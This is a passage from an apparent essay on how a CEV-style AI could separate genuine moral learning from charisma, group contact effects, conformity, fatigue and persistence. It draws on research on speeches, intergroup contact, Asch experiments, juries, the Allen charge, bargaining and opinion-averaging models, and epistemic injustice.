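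John Antonakis and colleagues objected in 2016 that researchers too often define charisma by its effects, which makes the concept useless for explaining those effects. They define it instead as signalling leadership through values, symbols and emotion. This lets them identify specific techniques, including metaphors, stories, contrasts, rhetorical questions, lists of three, and expressions of moral conviction or of confidence that the audience can reach an ambitious goal. Other techniques use the voice, face and hands.

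People can learn these techniques. In *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (2011), Antonakis, Marika Fenley and Sue Liechti trained managers in one study and 41 business students in another. The students gave a speech, received training, and gave the speech again six weeks later. Across the two studies, the training raised charisma ratings by about 0.6 standard deviations on average.

Charisma also affects what listeners do. For *Just Words? Just Speeches?*, Antonakis, Giovanna d'Adda, Roberto Weber and Christian Zehnder ran a field experiment in which temporary workers heard either a standard speech or a charismatic one before they started. Those who heard the charismatic speech produced about 17% more, an effect comparable to that of strong financial incentives. In laboratory games where people could contribute to a common fund, more charismatic speeches raised contributions by up to 19%, though the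 effect depended on the social setting.

The workers may have worked harder for a day without any change in their values. But the techniques of telling a story, asking a rhetorical question and sounding certain would work equally well for the preacher who calls the strangers kin and the one who calls them a temptation. Even if moral conviction is hard to fake, sincere conviction is poor evidence that a speaker is right when sincere people disagree, and training can evidently make speakers seem more charismatic without improving their judgment.

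In a 1973 study, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture to psychiatrists, psychologists and other educated professionals. They introduced him as Dr. Fox, an expert on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and coached him to give a lively talk full of contradictions and meaningless statements. The audiences rated it favourably.

A defence of rhetoric that goes back to Aristotle is that truth needs good speakers too. Ana may know that half the people in the camp are children without giving it much thought. If the preacher describes one girl boiling grass for her brothers, Ana learns hardly any new facts, but she better understands what she already knew. It would be perverse to discard this change because the preacher told the story well. A ban on eloquence would also favour whatever view people find easiest to accept, which during a famine is probably that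 the village should keep its grain.

### The dull-speaker test

The AI could find out what the preacher contributed by running its model of Ana again from before the sermon. This time, a speaker she has no feelings about would present the same facts, stories and arguments in a flat voice. If she still comes to favour sharing, the content was enough to change her mind. If she doesn't, the change probably depended on the preacher.

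It might also mean that she stopped listening. Shana Carpenter and colleagues (2013) showed people a short video of an instructor delivering the same script either fluently or haltingly. People who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more, but on a test they remembered about as much as the others. So dullness needn't prevent learning, at least in a short video, though it might in an hour-long talk. The AI should therefore make sure that Ana can state the dull speaker's case before it concludes that the case failed to convince her.

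It also has to decide what belongs to the case. The girl boiling grass does, if she exists, because she is part of what is happening in the camp, but the preacher's tears don't. Whether the word "kin" belongs depends on what it adds. If the preacher means that the villagers' grandparents were refugees too, the dull speaker can say so. If nobody can explain what the word adds, it probably persuaded Ana only because she adored the preacher.

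A second run could give the opposing case to an equally charismatic preacher. If Ana sides with whichever preacher she hears, but neither case moves her when a dull speaker presents it, the AI should discard both changes. The AI can make this comparison without knowing who should get the grain. But a dull speaker can still persuade people of something false, so the AI also has to check the facts in both sermons.

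The test needs adjusting for the neighbour and the woman with the child. Ana trusts the neighbour because of his past judgment, so the AI should imagine him as a dull speaker with the same record. If she would trust him less without his warm voice, some of her trust came from charm. For the woman, the AI could imagine that a villager Ana finds irritating had taken in the child, making the same sacrifices for the same reasons. If Ana would still wonder whether she ought to do more for the strangers, she was responding to what the woman did. If she would just find the villager more irritating, she may only have wanted to be like someone she already liked.

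## Contact with other groups and taking their perspective

Ana could get to know the strangers herself, as she does during her month in their camp, instead of learning about them from a preacher or a neighbour she admires. This looks like a good way to find out what other people are owed. But she may have come to like the strangers simply because she was there, and most people who spend time with another group may change less than she did.

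### Allport's conditions

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups can reduce prejudice if the conditions are right. Psychologists call this the contact hypothesis, and usually list four conditions:

- The two groups have equal status in the situation.
- They share a goal.
- They cooperate to reach it.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

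Ana's month in the camp meets these conditions poorly, because the strangers depend on her village for food. It would come closer if the headman asked villagers and strangers to dig a well together.

The usual explanations for why contact works are that people learn about the other group, become less anxious around its members and feel more empathy for them. When Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp compared these explanations in 2008, lower anxiety and greater empathy accounted for more of the effect than knowledge did. Pettigrew, Allport's student, had earlier suggested that contact also works because people who find themselves behaving in a friendly way adjust their attitudes to match.

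For a joint extrapolation, it matters which explanation is correct. Knowledge about the strangers gives Ana reasons for her attitude towards them. Losing her fear of them may help her judge more clearly, although swindlers also put people at ease. Adjusting her attitudes to her behaviour is the most doubtful route. If her mother makes her cook for the camp, she may decide that the strangers deserve the food to avoid feeling foolish. If her mother had made her guard the barn instead, she might just as easily have decided that they were thieves.

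### How much contact changes people

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to have contact with another group and registered in advance which results they would report. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) combined 41 such experiments, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. On average, contact alone reduced prejudice by 0.08 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%.

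Earlier estimates were much higher. Pettigrew and Tropp's *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006) combined 515 studies, but few were randomized, so tolerant people may have been more likely to seek out contact. Pettigrew and Tropp checked for this and didn't think it explained their result. In a 2019 review, Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green kept only randomized experiments with delayed measurements, which left 27. The average effect hardly changed, but it almost vanished in the three experiments with preregistered analysis plans. Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice* (2026) analysed 61 randomized experiments on in-person contact and found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish successes than failures. Correcting for this lowered the estimate from 0.29 to 0.24.

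| Analysis | Studies | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515, few of them randomized | 0.43 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 randomized | 0.39 |
| Clochard | 61 randomized, in person | 0.29 overall, 0.15 in registered experiments |
| Lowe | 41 randomized and registered | 0.08 for contact alone, 0.13 when combined with something else, such as training |

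Contact usually helps a little, and Lowe expects about three in four future programmes to reduce prejudice at least slightly. Failure to meet Allport's conditions doesn't seem to explain why the effects are small. In Lowe's data, in-person experiments that met all four conditions had no larger effects than the rest. Clochard found smaller effects where the groups shared goals more fully, though this could be because researchers who study contact without common goals write up only their most striking results. Experiments that vary one of the conditions tend to find that it helps, but not enough to make the effects large.

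Most of these experiments were short, with a median of one hour of contact, so they provide little evidence about the effects of growing up together. But longer contact hasn't clearly worked better. In Norway, researchers randomly assigned soldiers to shared rooms for an eight-week boot camp, where they had equal rank, common tasks and their officers' support. Living with soldiers from ethnic minorities improved their opinion of immigrants' work ethic but not their view of whether immigrants make Norway a better place to live. The soldiers seem to have corrected a belief without much change in what they wanted for their country.

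### Teammates and opponents

Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, studied people with much stronger reasons for distrust. The Islamic State had driven Christians from their homes, and many believed their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa organized two-month football leagues for displaced Christians and added extra players to each team. These players were Muslims on some randomly chosen teams and Christians on the others.

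Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. But they weren't detectably more likely to use a voucher for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event. They also blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before, though they agreed more that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

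For *Types of Contact* (2021), Lowe randomly assigned men from different castes in India to cricket teams and randomly chose which teams played each other. Men with more teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines and showed less favouritism towards their own caste. Men who faced more opponents from other castes generally interacted less with other castes afterwards. According to the account in Ideas for India, the friendships extended beyond the team, but having teammates from other castes didn't make men trust other castes more in a standard economic game.

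The cricket leagues illustrate a risk in designing a joint extrapolation. The men from other castes were much the same people whether they were teammates or opponents, so the difference in how players felt about them came largely from how the teams and matches were arranged. An AI that decides who cooperates with whom in its model would have the same kind of power over whom people come to care about.

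Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the effects of contact typically extend to the whole group, and Clochard also finds group-level effects. But when Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiments, effects on attitudes to the whole group were 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people participants had met. Few experiments measured both, so this is only suggestive. It would also be reasonable for participants to generalize only partly, since meeting three good teammates is little evidence about millions of other people. Lowe suggests that contact may sometimes be most useful when it shows people how much the members of a group differ, so that they generalize less.

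A narrow effect might be enough for Ana, because the village only has to decide about the families she met. CEV requires people to form views about billions of others they will never meet, which is where the experiments are least encouraging.

### Stories on the doorstep

Activists have tried a quicker method called deep canvassing, in which they visit voters, ask for their views without criticizing them and exchange personal stories. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested it in South Florida for *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). A single conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

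Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested which part of a conversation with canvassers changed voters' attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants. Some voters heard arguments and corrections of common misconceptions. With others, the canvassers also told stories about immigrants and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. A control group talked briefly about something else. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. When the canvassers added stories, voters strongly supported 33% of the inclusive policies on average, compared with 29% in the control group, and the difference in attitudes lasted at least four months.

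Later experiments narrowed this down. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) found that the conversations worked just as well without prompts to recall a similar experience of one's own. Hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group was enough. *Listen for a change?* describes an experiment with 1,485 Americans that separately varied whether canvassers told a story about an undocumented immigrant and whether they listened well. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser, but the story changed their attitudes just as much without it. Meeting a member of the group also seems to add little. Lowe reanalysed the earlier canvassing data and found that canvassers who were themselves transgender or immigrants had little more lasting effect than those who weren't.

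Stories were therefore more persuasive than arguments, whereas lists of facts worked best in the AI persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. This may be because the canvassers had only a few minutes and were discussing groups that people often have strong feelings about. *When hearts meet minds* (2025) compares the two approaches on the topic of refugees and reports that facts and hearing a refugee's perspective complement each other.

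Kalla and Broockman's explanation for the power of stories raises a difficulty for the reasons view. Earlier research found that people see stories as less manipulative than arguments, argue back less, and become less critical as they get absorbed. A voter who stops arguing back may finally notice something important about immigrants' lives. But he is also less likely to ask whether the story is typical, and a story about an immigrant who robbed a man might persuade him just as easily. To tell whether the voter learned something, we would need to see whether he keeps his new view after hearing how common each kind of case is.

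### Imagining a view and being told it

People often recommend imagining another person's perspective as a substitute for meeting them. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments on whether this helps people understand what others think and feel. About two thirds of people in a preliminary survey expected it to, but it did not consistently improve accuracy in the experiments. Participants relied less on their own point of view, but what they used instead was no more accurate.

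In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would answer 20 questions about their opinions. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner, and others spent that time asking their partner about the questions.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly correct answers, out of 20 | Correct answers the predictor expected |
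|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined being the partner | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about all 20 questions | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Predictors clearly became more accurate when they asked the other person, and probably slightly less accurate when they imagined that person's perspective. Those who asked about only half the questions improved only on that half. Everyone was far too confident, and the most confident predictors weren't noticeably more accurate. In *Be Mindwise*, Epley adds that imagining an opponent's view can drive the two sides further apart.

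This means that the people in a joint extrapolation should hear from each other and not just try harder to imagine each other. But when the modelled Ana asks a modelled stranger what he needs, his answer is only the AI's guess, which may be wrong. The AI would presumably know far more about the real stranger than most people know about their partners, so its guesses might be excellent. Still, a husband who has lived with his wife for ten years also thinks he knows her, and the experiment gives little reason to trust that feeling. It would be safest for the AI to ask real people as much as it can before it models them, and to check its predictions against answers it hasn't yet seen.

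### What Ana can learn only from the strangers

The best reason to keep the change from Ana's month in the camp is that the month can teach her things no argument in the village could have included, because no villager knew them. She might find out that parents in the camp pretend to have eaten so that their children will take the last of the food, or that families fear being separated more than they fear hunger. Some of what she learns may be impossible to convey in words, as Paul thinks is true of becoming a parent.

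The AI could separate what Ana learned from the affection that came with it by modeling her spending the month with equally hungry families whom she finds hard to like. If she still concludes that they have a claim to the grain, she has learned something about hunger. If she concludes that only likeable families do, her earlier conclusion probably came mostly from her friendships.

### Sympathy for whoever is in view

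One objection is that contact makes people unfair to everyone they haven't met. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) had participants listen to an interview with a fatally ill ten-year-old girl, asking some to stay objective and others to imagine how she felt. Everyone could then move her up a charity's waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About a third of those asked to stay objective did so, compared with almost three quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings. In a related experiment, people who had favoured someone out of empathy agreed that this was less fair.

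Ana could make the same mistake by giving grain to the families she knows and forgetting another camp two valleys away, or the village's own children next winter. Meeting those people too would help, but she can't meet everyone, and nobody can meet people who haven't been born. It seems better for Ana to use contact to find out what people need, and then decide by a rule that she would also apply to people she hasn't met. The participants who admitted that they had been unfair could still make the judgment this requires, even though they had acted on sympathy instead.

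### Friendliness that makes people ask for less

Contact can also make people who are worse off less likely to push for change. Tamar Saguy and colleagues (2009) divided participants into two groups and gave one the power to distribute course credits. The groups first talked about either what they had in common or how they differed. After talking about what they had in common, the group without power expected a fairer share, but the group with power favoured itself as much as it did after talking about differences. In a survey by the same researchers, Arab citizens of Israel with more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer were less supportive of social change.

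Tabea Hässler and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern among 12,997 people in 69 countries. Members of advantaged groups who had more contact with disadvantaged groups tended to support change towards equality more, while members of disadvantaged groups who had more contact with advantaged ones generally supported it less. These are correlations, so the explanation may be that people who are angry about inequality avoid the group that benefits from it. The results varied with how the researchers measured contact and support. In both kinds of group, people who had more contact were more willing to work together for equality.

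This is a particular danger for CEV because its low bar for objections protects the strangers only if they object. If the villagers charm the strangers for a month but give them very little, the strangers may stop objecting, and the AI could mistake their politeness for agreement.

In an experiment by Julia Becker and colleagues (2013), friendly contact made members of disadvantaged groups less willing to act against inequality, but not when the person from the advantaged group said that the inequality was unjust. So the villagers' friendliness may do less harm if they also admit how much grain they have and who decided that the strangers shouldn't get any. The AI can supply the facts about the grain even if the villagers don't, and then check whether the strangers still ask for so little.

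### A month with raiders

If Ana can become kinder by living with hungry families, she might become crueller by living with raiders. She would make friends among them, get used to what they do and perhaps start to find her own village's scruples quaint. Psychologists' explanations for the good effects of contact would apply here too.

Some experiments suggest that contact within a group can either increase or reduce discrimination against people outside it. In Nigeria, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren assigned Christian and Muslim men to job training. Men in classes of a single religion later discriminated more against the other religion than men who had received no training, though Lowe found no general pattern of this kind across five experiments. In Chennai, by contrast, the economist Webb found that discussing hiring decisions with two neighbours eliminated people's discrimination against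 transgender workers, apparently because most of what the neighbours said was supportive.

A defender of contact can answer that understanding the raiders is different from joining them. Ana may learn, without coming to enjoy raiding, that they raid because another group burned their fields, which would help the village decide how to treat them. She should also spend a month with the people they rob, since time with the raiders shows her only one side of what they do. If she knew both sides well and still came to admire the raiders, we would probably want to say that something had gone wrong, but it would be hard to blame a lack of contact.

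### Does growth have to mean inclusion?

Much of the research on contact between groups treats greater inclusiveness as the good outcome. Lowe and Clochard both record an effect as positive when people become less prejudiced or relations between the groups improve, which makes sense for testing whether a programme reduces prejudice. But if an AI used the same scoring to decide which influences to keep, it would be judging them by their results, counting contact as moral growth when it made people more inclusive and as corruption when it made them less so.

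In the other column of Ana's table, she spends the month watching the strangers drive off people hungrier than they are, and decides that the strangers have no claim to the grain. A researcher who studies contact between groups would record this as a backlash. But what she saw is real evidence about how far the strangers can be trusted to share, even if it is a poor reason to let their children starve. If the AI keeps what she learns in one column, it has to do the same for the other.

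The AI should also be careful about arranging pleasant encounters. Mousa limited the Muslim players to people who were themselves displaced, partly so that Christians wouldn't meet anyone who had collaborated with the Islamic State. This was right for safety, but it meant that the Christians met a selected group of Muslims. Allport's conditions are meant to reduce prejudice, so an AI that imposed them throughout its model would be choosing how people's values change. It would be fairer to let people meet a representative sample of one another, including some they will dislike, and to keep them safe without making sure that they get along.

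Experiments could help settle whether contact teaches people about each other or just makes them fond of whoever they meet. Researchers could measure how generous several groups are, then randomly assign participants to spend time with a generous group or a stingy one. Lowe proposes something similar, a laboratory study in which researchers know how much each encounter should teach a perfectly rational learner. If participants warmed equally to both groups, that would count against treating their warmth as moral learning. If they warmed mainly to the generous group and could also predict accurately what both groups wanted, contact would look much more like a source of knowledge. The researchers could then ask participants to divide money between someone they had met and a needier person they hadn't, since understanding one group accurately does little to help people outside it. Even then,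 Ana would have to decide what she owes to stingy people, who can be just as needy as generous ones.

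## Agreement reached through conformity, persistence and fatigue

Ana can come to agree with her village without meeting the strangers or hearing a new argument about them. She might conform to her neighbours, or give in on the third night of a meeting. Nobody threatens her in either case. An AI looking for coherence would find the village in agreement, and would have to work out whether that agreement was based on anything about the strangers or the grain.

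### Lines on a card

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Each participant sat with six to eight others who were secretly working for Asch. In some rounds, these accomplices all called out the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. The 123 participants gave wrong answers in 36.8% of those rounds, although people judging the lines alone almost never made a mistake.

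Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, using five accomplices per group. The error rate was 33%, and still 25% among participants who earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. They then asked five political questions. For each question, the accomplices all said yes in some groups and no in others.

| Who should have more power or freedom in Switzerland? | Participants saying yes when the group said yes | Participants saying yes when the group said no |
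|---|---|---|
| The federal government (power) | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions (power) | 72% | 29% |
| The employers' association (power) | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens (liberties) | 81% | 33% |
| Companies (freedom) | 46% | 8% |

The average gap was 38 percentage points. We can't tell from this how many participants gave up an opinion they already held, because none of them answered alone first, and Franzen and Mader suspect that many had rarely thought about these questions. The participants also answered aloud in front of strangers, so some may have said yes without believing it.

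### Two reasons to go along

When Asch interviewed his participants afterwards, some said they had decided that the rest of the group must be right. Others had known the group was wrong but hadn't wanted to spoil his results. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard called the first kind of influence informational, where people treat others' answers as evidence, and the second normative, where they go along to avoid disapproval.

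Only informational influence could count as learning, because neighbours who have judged separately give Ana evidence about the strangers. If she agrees because she dreads being the odd one out, she has learned only how her neighbours treat people who disagree, and she would have agreed just as readily if they had called the strangers thieves.

One way to tell the two apart is to make accuracy matter more. In an experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, Baron and colleagues gave 90 people eyewitness tasks alongside two accomplices who answered wrongly. Offering money for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. This makes sense if people who badly want to be right rely on their own judgment for easy questions and on other people's for hard ones. However, the experiment was small, and the results of later studies of payment conflict.

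Nobody can pay Ana for a correct answer about what the village owes, but the AI could ask for her opinion where no neighbour would hear it. If she then changes her answer, she was probably avoiding disapproval, but the group may have influenced her even if she doesn't. In an early experiment by Richard Crutchfield, participants answered anonymously, yet 58% of those under group pressure agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of those answering alone. Some may have trusted the group's judgment, though the group probably knew no more about free speech than they did.

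The two kinds of influence also mix. Suppose three villagers back the majority only to avoid trouble. Ana, who doesn't mind standing out, assumes they are three more people who have thought about the question, and she joins them. The next villager counts Ana as well. Everyone after the first three may be reasoning sensibly, but they are mistaking the first three's conformity for considered agreement. To separate the two influences, the AI would again need to know what each person thought before hearing the others.

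The effects of argument and social pressure are harder to separate in real discussions, where people encounter both at once. In Mallinson and Hatemi's *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (2018), 58 people gave their opinion on a local political issue. Of those who then discussed it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information against their view. The people in the discussions may have heard better arguments than the others read, or they may have found it harder to disagree in person.

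### Twelve people who have to agree

American criminal juries, which generally must reach a unanimous verdict, are the best-studied groups that have to agree. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reported that the minority on the first ballot prevailed in only about one case in ten, and they concluded that deliberation mattered little.

Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues point out in *The Hung Jury* that this conclusion rested on few cases. They compare it with National Center for State Courts data from 382 felony trials in four American courts. Of 89 juries that strongly favoured conviction on the first ballot, 11 acquitted, and of 71 that strongly favoured acquittal, 3 convicted. About four in ten jurors also said that their jury first voted in the middle of its deliberations or later, so many first ballots already reflected a good deal of discussion.

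A large majority can win without undue pressure because the evidence is clear, so it helps to know what the jurors thought privately. The National Center's researchers asked them what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) found that between 38% and 54% of juries, depending on the counting method, included at least one juror who would have decided differently alone. There were 351 such jurors, about a tenth of the total. Of these, 269 went along with the majority and 82 held out, leaving the jury "hung", or unable to reach a verdict.

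The jurors who went along with the majority had been less certain on the first vote than those in the majority, and found it harder to make up their minds. Of the jurors who privately favoured acquittal, 35% held out, compared with 12.5% of those who favoured conviction. This is probably because jurors are legally required to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, so a juror with doubts can feel that holding out is part of the job.

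Not all 269 had given in to improper pressure. Some may have thought the question was about their view before the deliberations, and others may have thought the law required a verdict they disliked. *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) suggests that jurors can see reaching a verdict together as part of their role, and that this may help them set aside private biases. Still, an AI that took the announced verdict as the considered judgment of all twelve jurors would often be wrong about at least one of them.

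### The judge's instruction

When a jury reports that it is stuck, the judge may give an Allen charge, which is named after an 1896 Supreme Court case and which lawyers also call the dynamite charge. The traditional instruction tells jurors not to give up their honest opinions, but asks those in the minority to reconsider because most of the others disagree.

In *Dynamite Charge*, Kassin, Smith and Tulloch (1990) tested the dynamite charge on 72 mock jurors, who voted and passed notes believing their group was split three to one. Half of them received the charge after the third round. Among these jurors, those in the minority felt coerced and changed their votes, while those in the majority put more pressure on the other side. In *Effects of the Dynamite Charge on the Deliberations of Deadlocked Mock Juries*, Smith and Kassin (1993) studied 63 deadlocked groups. Jurors in the minority again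 felt coerced and changed their votes after the charge, and those in the majority felt less pressure.

The charge's effect in real trials is less clear. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues had information on 57 juries that were having trouble reaching a verdict, 20 of which received an Allen-type charge. Ten of those 20 reached a verdict and ten hung on at least one count. The 16 juries that received no help also split evenly. But the numbers are small, and judges may have used the charge on the most stubborn juries.

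The charge mixes the two kinds of influence. A judge can reasonably ask a juror to consider why ten sensible people disagree with her, since they may have noticed something she missed. But by then she has spent days hearing their reasons, so reminding her that she is outnumbered puts more pressure on her without giving her any new evidence.

### Wearing people down

Thimsen, Bornstein and Miller (2009), in *The Dynamite Charge*, describe the 2007 trial of John White, who had shot a teenager he believed was part of a mob coming to attack him. After four days of deliberation, the last eleven hours long, the jury told the judge that it couldn't agree. The judge said the jurors might have to come back the next day, a Sunday just before Christmas. Forty-five minutes later they convicted White of manslaughter. François Larché, one of two jurors who had been reluctant to convict, later called the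 process a joke and said he had just wanted to leave.

In a 2014 essay on the ethics of manipulation, the philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that wearing people down is wrong because it uses up the self-control they need to resist pressure, and they may then form intentions that conflict with their considered values. If the villagers keep Ana at the meeting until she can't resist any longer, her vote is poor evidence of what she cares about.

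Cholbi based this on "ego depletion", the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. The evidence for it has since become much weaker. A joint test by 23 laboratories in 2016, with more than 2,000 people, found an average effect close to zero. A second project, published in 2021 with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people, found an effect barely larger. Roy Baumeister, who developed the theory, still defends it. The tasks may have been too short to tire anyone, which would explain the small effects.

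Cholbi's moral argument can hold without the theory. People do get sleepy, and a third night of argument is much more tiring than a few minutes at a laboratory computer. The AI could check whether fatigue changed Ana's mind by rerunning the meeting as morning sessions with a full night's sleep between them. It could also model people who never tire. But Larché may have given in because he would have lost his Sunday by staying, and a well-rested juror might have done the same.

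### Patience without tiredness

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model of bargaining in 1982 in which nobody ever gets tired. Suppose the headman and a spokesman for the strangers have to divide a store of grain by taking turns to make offers. Both would rather have their share sooner. A discount factor measures how patient each of them is, so for someone with a factor of 0.9, a sack in the next round is worth nine tenths of a sack now. Rubinstein proved that if both are rational and know each other's factors, they settle on the very first offer. The person who makes it keeps this share:

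(1 − b) / (1 − ab)

Here a is the proposer's discount factor and b is the other person's. If the headman goes first with a factor of 0.9 and the spokesman's is 0.8, the headman keeps 0.2/0.28, or 71%. The spokesman accepts the remaining 29% because refusing would gain him nothing. He could keep 36% by making the next offer, but the delay would reduce its value to him to 0.8 × 36%, which is also 29%.

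If we swap the two factors, the headman keeps only 36%, solely because the strangers can now wait more easily than he can. The formula doesn't include who grew the grain or who needs it. Need may even reduce the strangers' share, since hungry people can't wait long.

A bargain over grain needn't change anyone's values, but people can also bargain over what to say they value. If the villagers have to agree on one statement of what they owe to outsiders, those who mind delay least can hold out for their own wording. The children may then learn that statement as what their village believes.

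### Repetition without tiredness

Persistence can also change sincere opinions. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions. Suppose an opinion of 0 means that the strangers have no claim to the grain, and 1 means that they have a full claim. Everyone starts at 0 except the preacher, who stays at 1. In each round, the others give 10% of the weight to his opinion and 90% to their own shared opinion.

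The villagers are at 0.10 after one round and 0.19 after two. After t rounds they are at 1 − 0.9ᵗ, which reaches 0.90 in round 22. The result is the same for ten villagers or ten thousand. If they gave the preacher only 1% of the weight, they would still reach 0.90 after 230 rounds, and an extrapolation might have time for many more than that. A villager who is equally stubborn at 0 and gets equal weight could stop him, and the rest would then settle at 0.5.

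The villagers mistakenly treat the preacher's opinion as new evidence every time they hear it. People who think better should notice that he has said nothing new since the first round, so CEV's idealization might help. It wouldn't help in Rubinstein's model, where everyone is already perfectly rational. Even clever listeners could have trouble with a preacher who rephrases his point each time. They might also reason that someone who has heard all their objections and still hasn't changed his mind must know something they don't.

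### The holdout may be right

In DeGroot's model the preacher wins whether he is right or wrong, so his winning doesn't show that he should have given way. Sometimes the person who refuses to give way is the only one who has noticed a problem. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found that holdout jurors seemed to have principled reasons, such as ambiguous evidence or a disagreement about how the law applied. The 11 juries that moved from a strong majority for conviction to an acquittal could do so only because somebody kept arguing. If Ana were the only villager who cared about the strangers, we would probably call her persistence courageous.

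People who are wrong can also persuade others by being persistent. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six that each included two accomplices. When the accomplices consistently called every slide green, the real participants said "green" about 8% of the time. When the accomplices were inconsistent and called only some of the slides green, the figure was about 1%.

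A holdout therefore deserves a proper hearing, but her refusal to change her mind is weak evidence that she is right. The AI could check what changed the others' minds by running the discussion again with her arguments stated once, clearly, and with time for questions. If the others still agree with her, her arguments were probably enough to persuade them, but if they agree only after hearing her arguments many times, they may have done so just to end the discussion.

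### Ways to protect disagreement

The simplest remedy is a confidential final judgment, as in deliberative polls. It would have revealed Larché's disagreement, because he was aware of it. Among the jurors Waters and Hans studied, those who disagreed with the verdict were more likely to have served on juries that used secret ballots, but this may only mean that divided juries choose to vote secretly. A confidential judgment also would not help Ana if she has by then come to hold the view she gave in to, because she would report it sincerely.

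In her case, the AI needs to keep a record of dissent. Suppose she objects on the second night that the strangers' children will starve, and falls silent on the third. The AI can keep her objection open until she, or someone else who shared it, can explain what answered it. This fits CEV's rule that objections need less support than positive demands, because people could no longer remove an objection by outlasting the person who raised it.

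Making dissent visible also helps other dissenters. When Asch gave participants one partner who answered correctly, they went along with the majority about a quarter as often. Kalven and Zeisel thought that a lone juror could hold out to the end only if others had agreed with her at the start. A commentary on FindLaw suggests that an 11–1 vote may become 12–0 through conformity, while two dissenters can make the other ten listen. But people who have put their name to an opinion may be reluctant to change it, so it might be better to publish objections anonymously.

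When the discussion stops also matters. A fixed deadline gives power to whoever minds it least, as the threat of a Sunday in court did in White's trial. It is safer to stop when people run out of new evidence and objections, as in an ideal discussion. The discussion shouldn't also have to continue until opinions settle, because in DeGroot's model they settle only when the preacher has won. People sometimes need to hear an argument several times to understand it, so listeners should be able to ask for it again, but the speaker shouldn't be able to force them to hear it again.

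Before stopping, the AI could ask people what they still disagree about. Arizona lets deadlocked juries tell the judge which issues divide them, so that the lawyers can address those issues. This directs jurors back to the case, whereas the Allen charge directs them to the vote count. Smith and Kassin tried a related method with mock jurors, using a transcript to turn their attention back to the evidence, and got mixed results.

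The most direct remedy is to drop the requirement of unanimity. Majority rule removes some of the pressure on holdouts, but Hannaford-Agor and colleagues cite research showing that juries that use it deliberate for less time and often stop once they have enough votes. CEV needs neither unanimity nor majority rule because it can leave a question open, so nobody has to give in for the process to end.

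But leaving a question open has consequences. The village already has the grain, so if the AI does nothing until people agree, the villagers keep it and the strangers go hungry. Anyone who wants that result only has to keep disagreeing. The AI would have to decide what happens in the meantime without an agreement to base that decision on. It might, for instance, feed the strangers from part of the store while the discussion continues.

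## Unequal voice and credibility in idealized discussion

Suppose the headman feeds the strangers for now and also lets them speak at the meeting as often as anyone else. A villager who assumes that hungry people exaggerate may still discount what they say, and a stranger may be unable to explain a wrong that nobody has yet named. An accurate model of the villagers would reproduce these failures, and the AI might then mistake a one-sided discussion for a fair one.

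### Two ways of not being heard

Most work on this problem starts from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, which is about wrongs that people suffer as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes someone less than he should because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* recounts Fricker's example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects that Ripley was involved when her fiancé, Dickie, disappeared, because Ripley has the rings Dickie told her he would never take off. This is good evidence, but Dickie's father dismisses it as female intuition.

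Some underestimates of a speaker's credibility are honest mistakes. Fricker discusses Solomon, a boy from a small rural community who grows up believing that women are bad at abstract thinking and has never met any evidence against this. If he still believes it after studying alongside very capable women at university, he is prejudiced. CEV's clause about knowing more would correct the young Solomon but might not correct the older one. Fricker also thinks that a stereotype can affect how we perceive people even after we have rejected it, as when a feminist who believes in equality reacts badly to female candidates. So Ana could learn every relevant fact about the strangers and still hear whining whenever one of them spoke.

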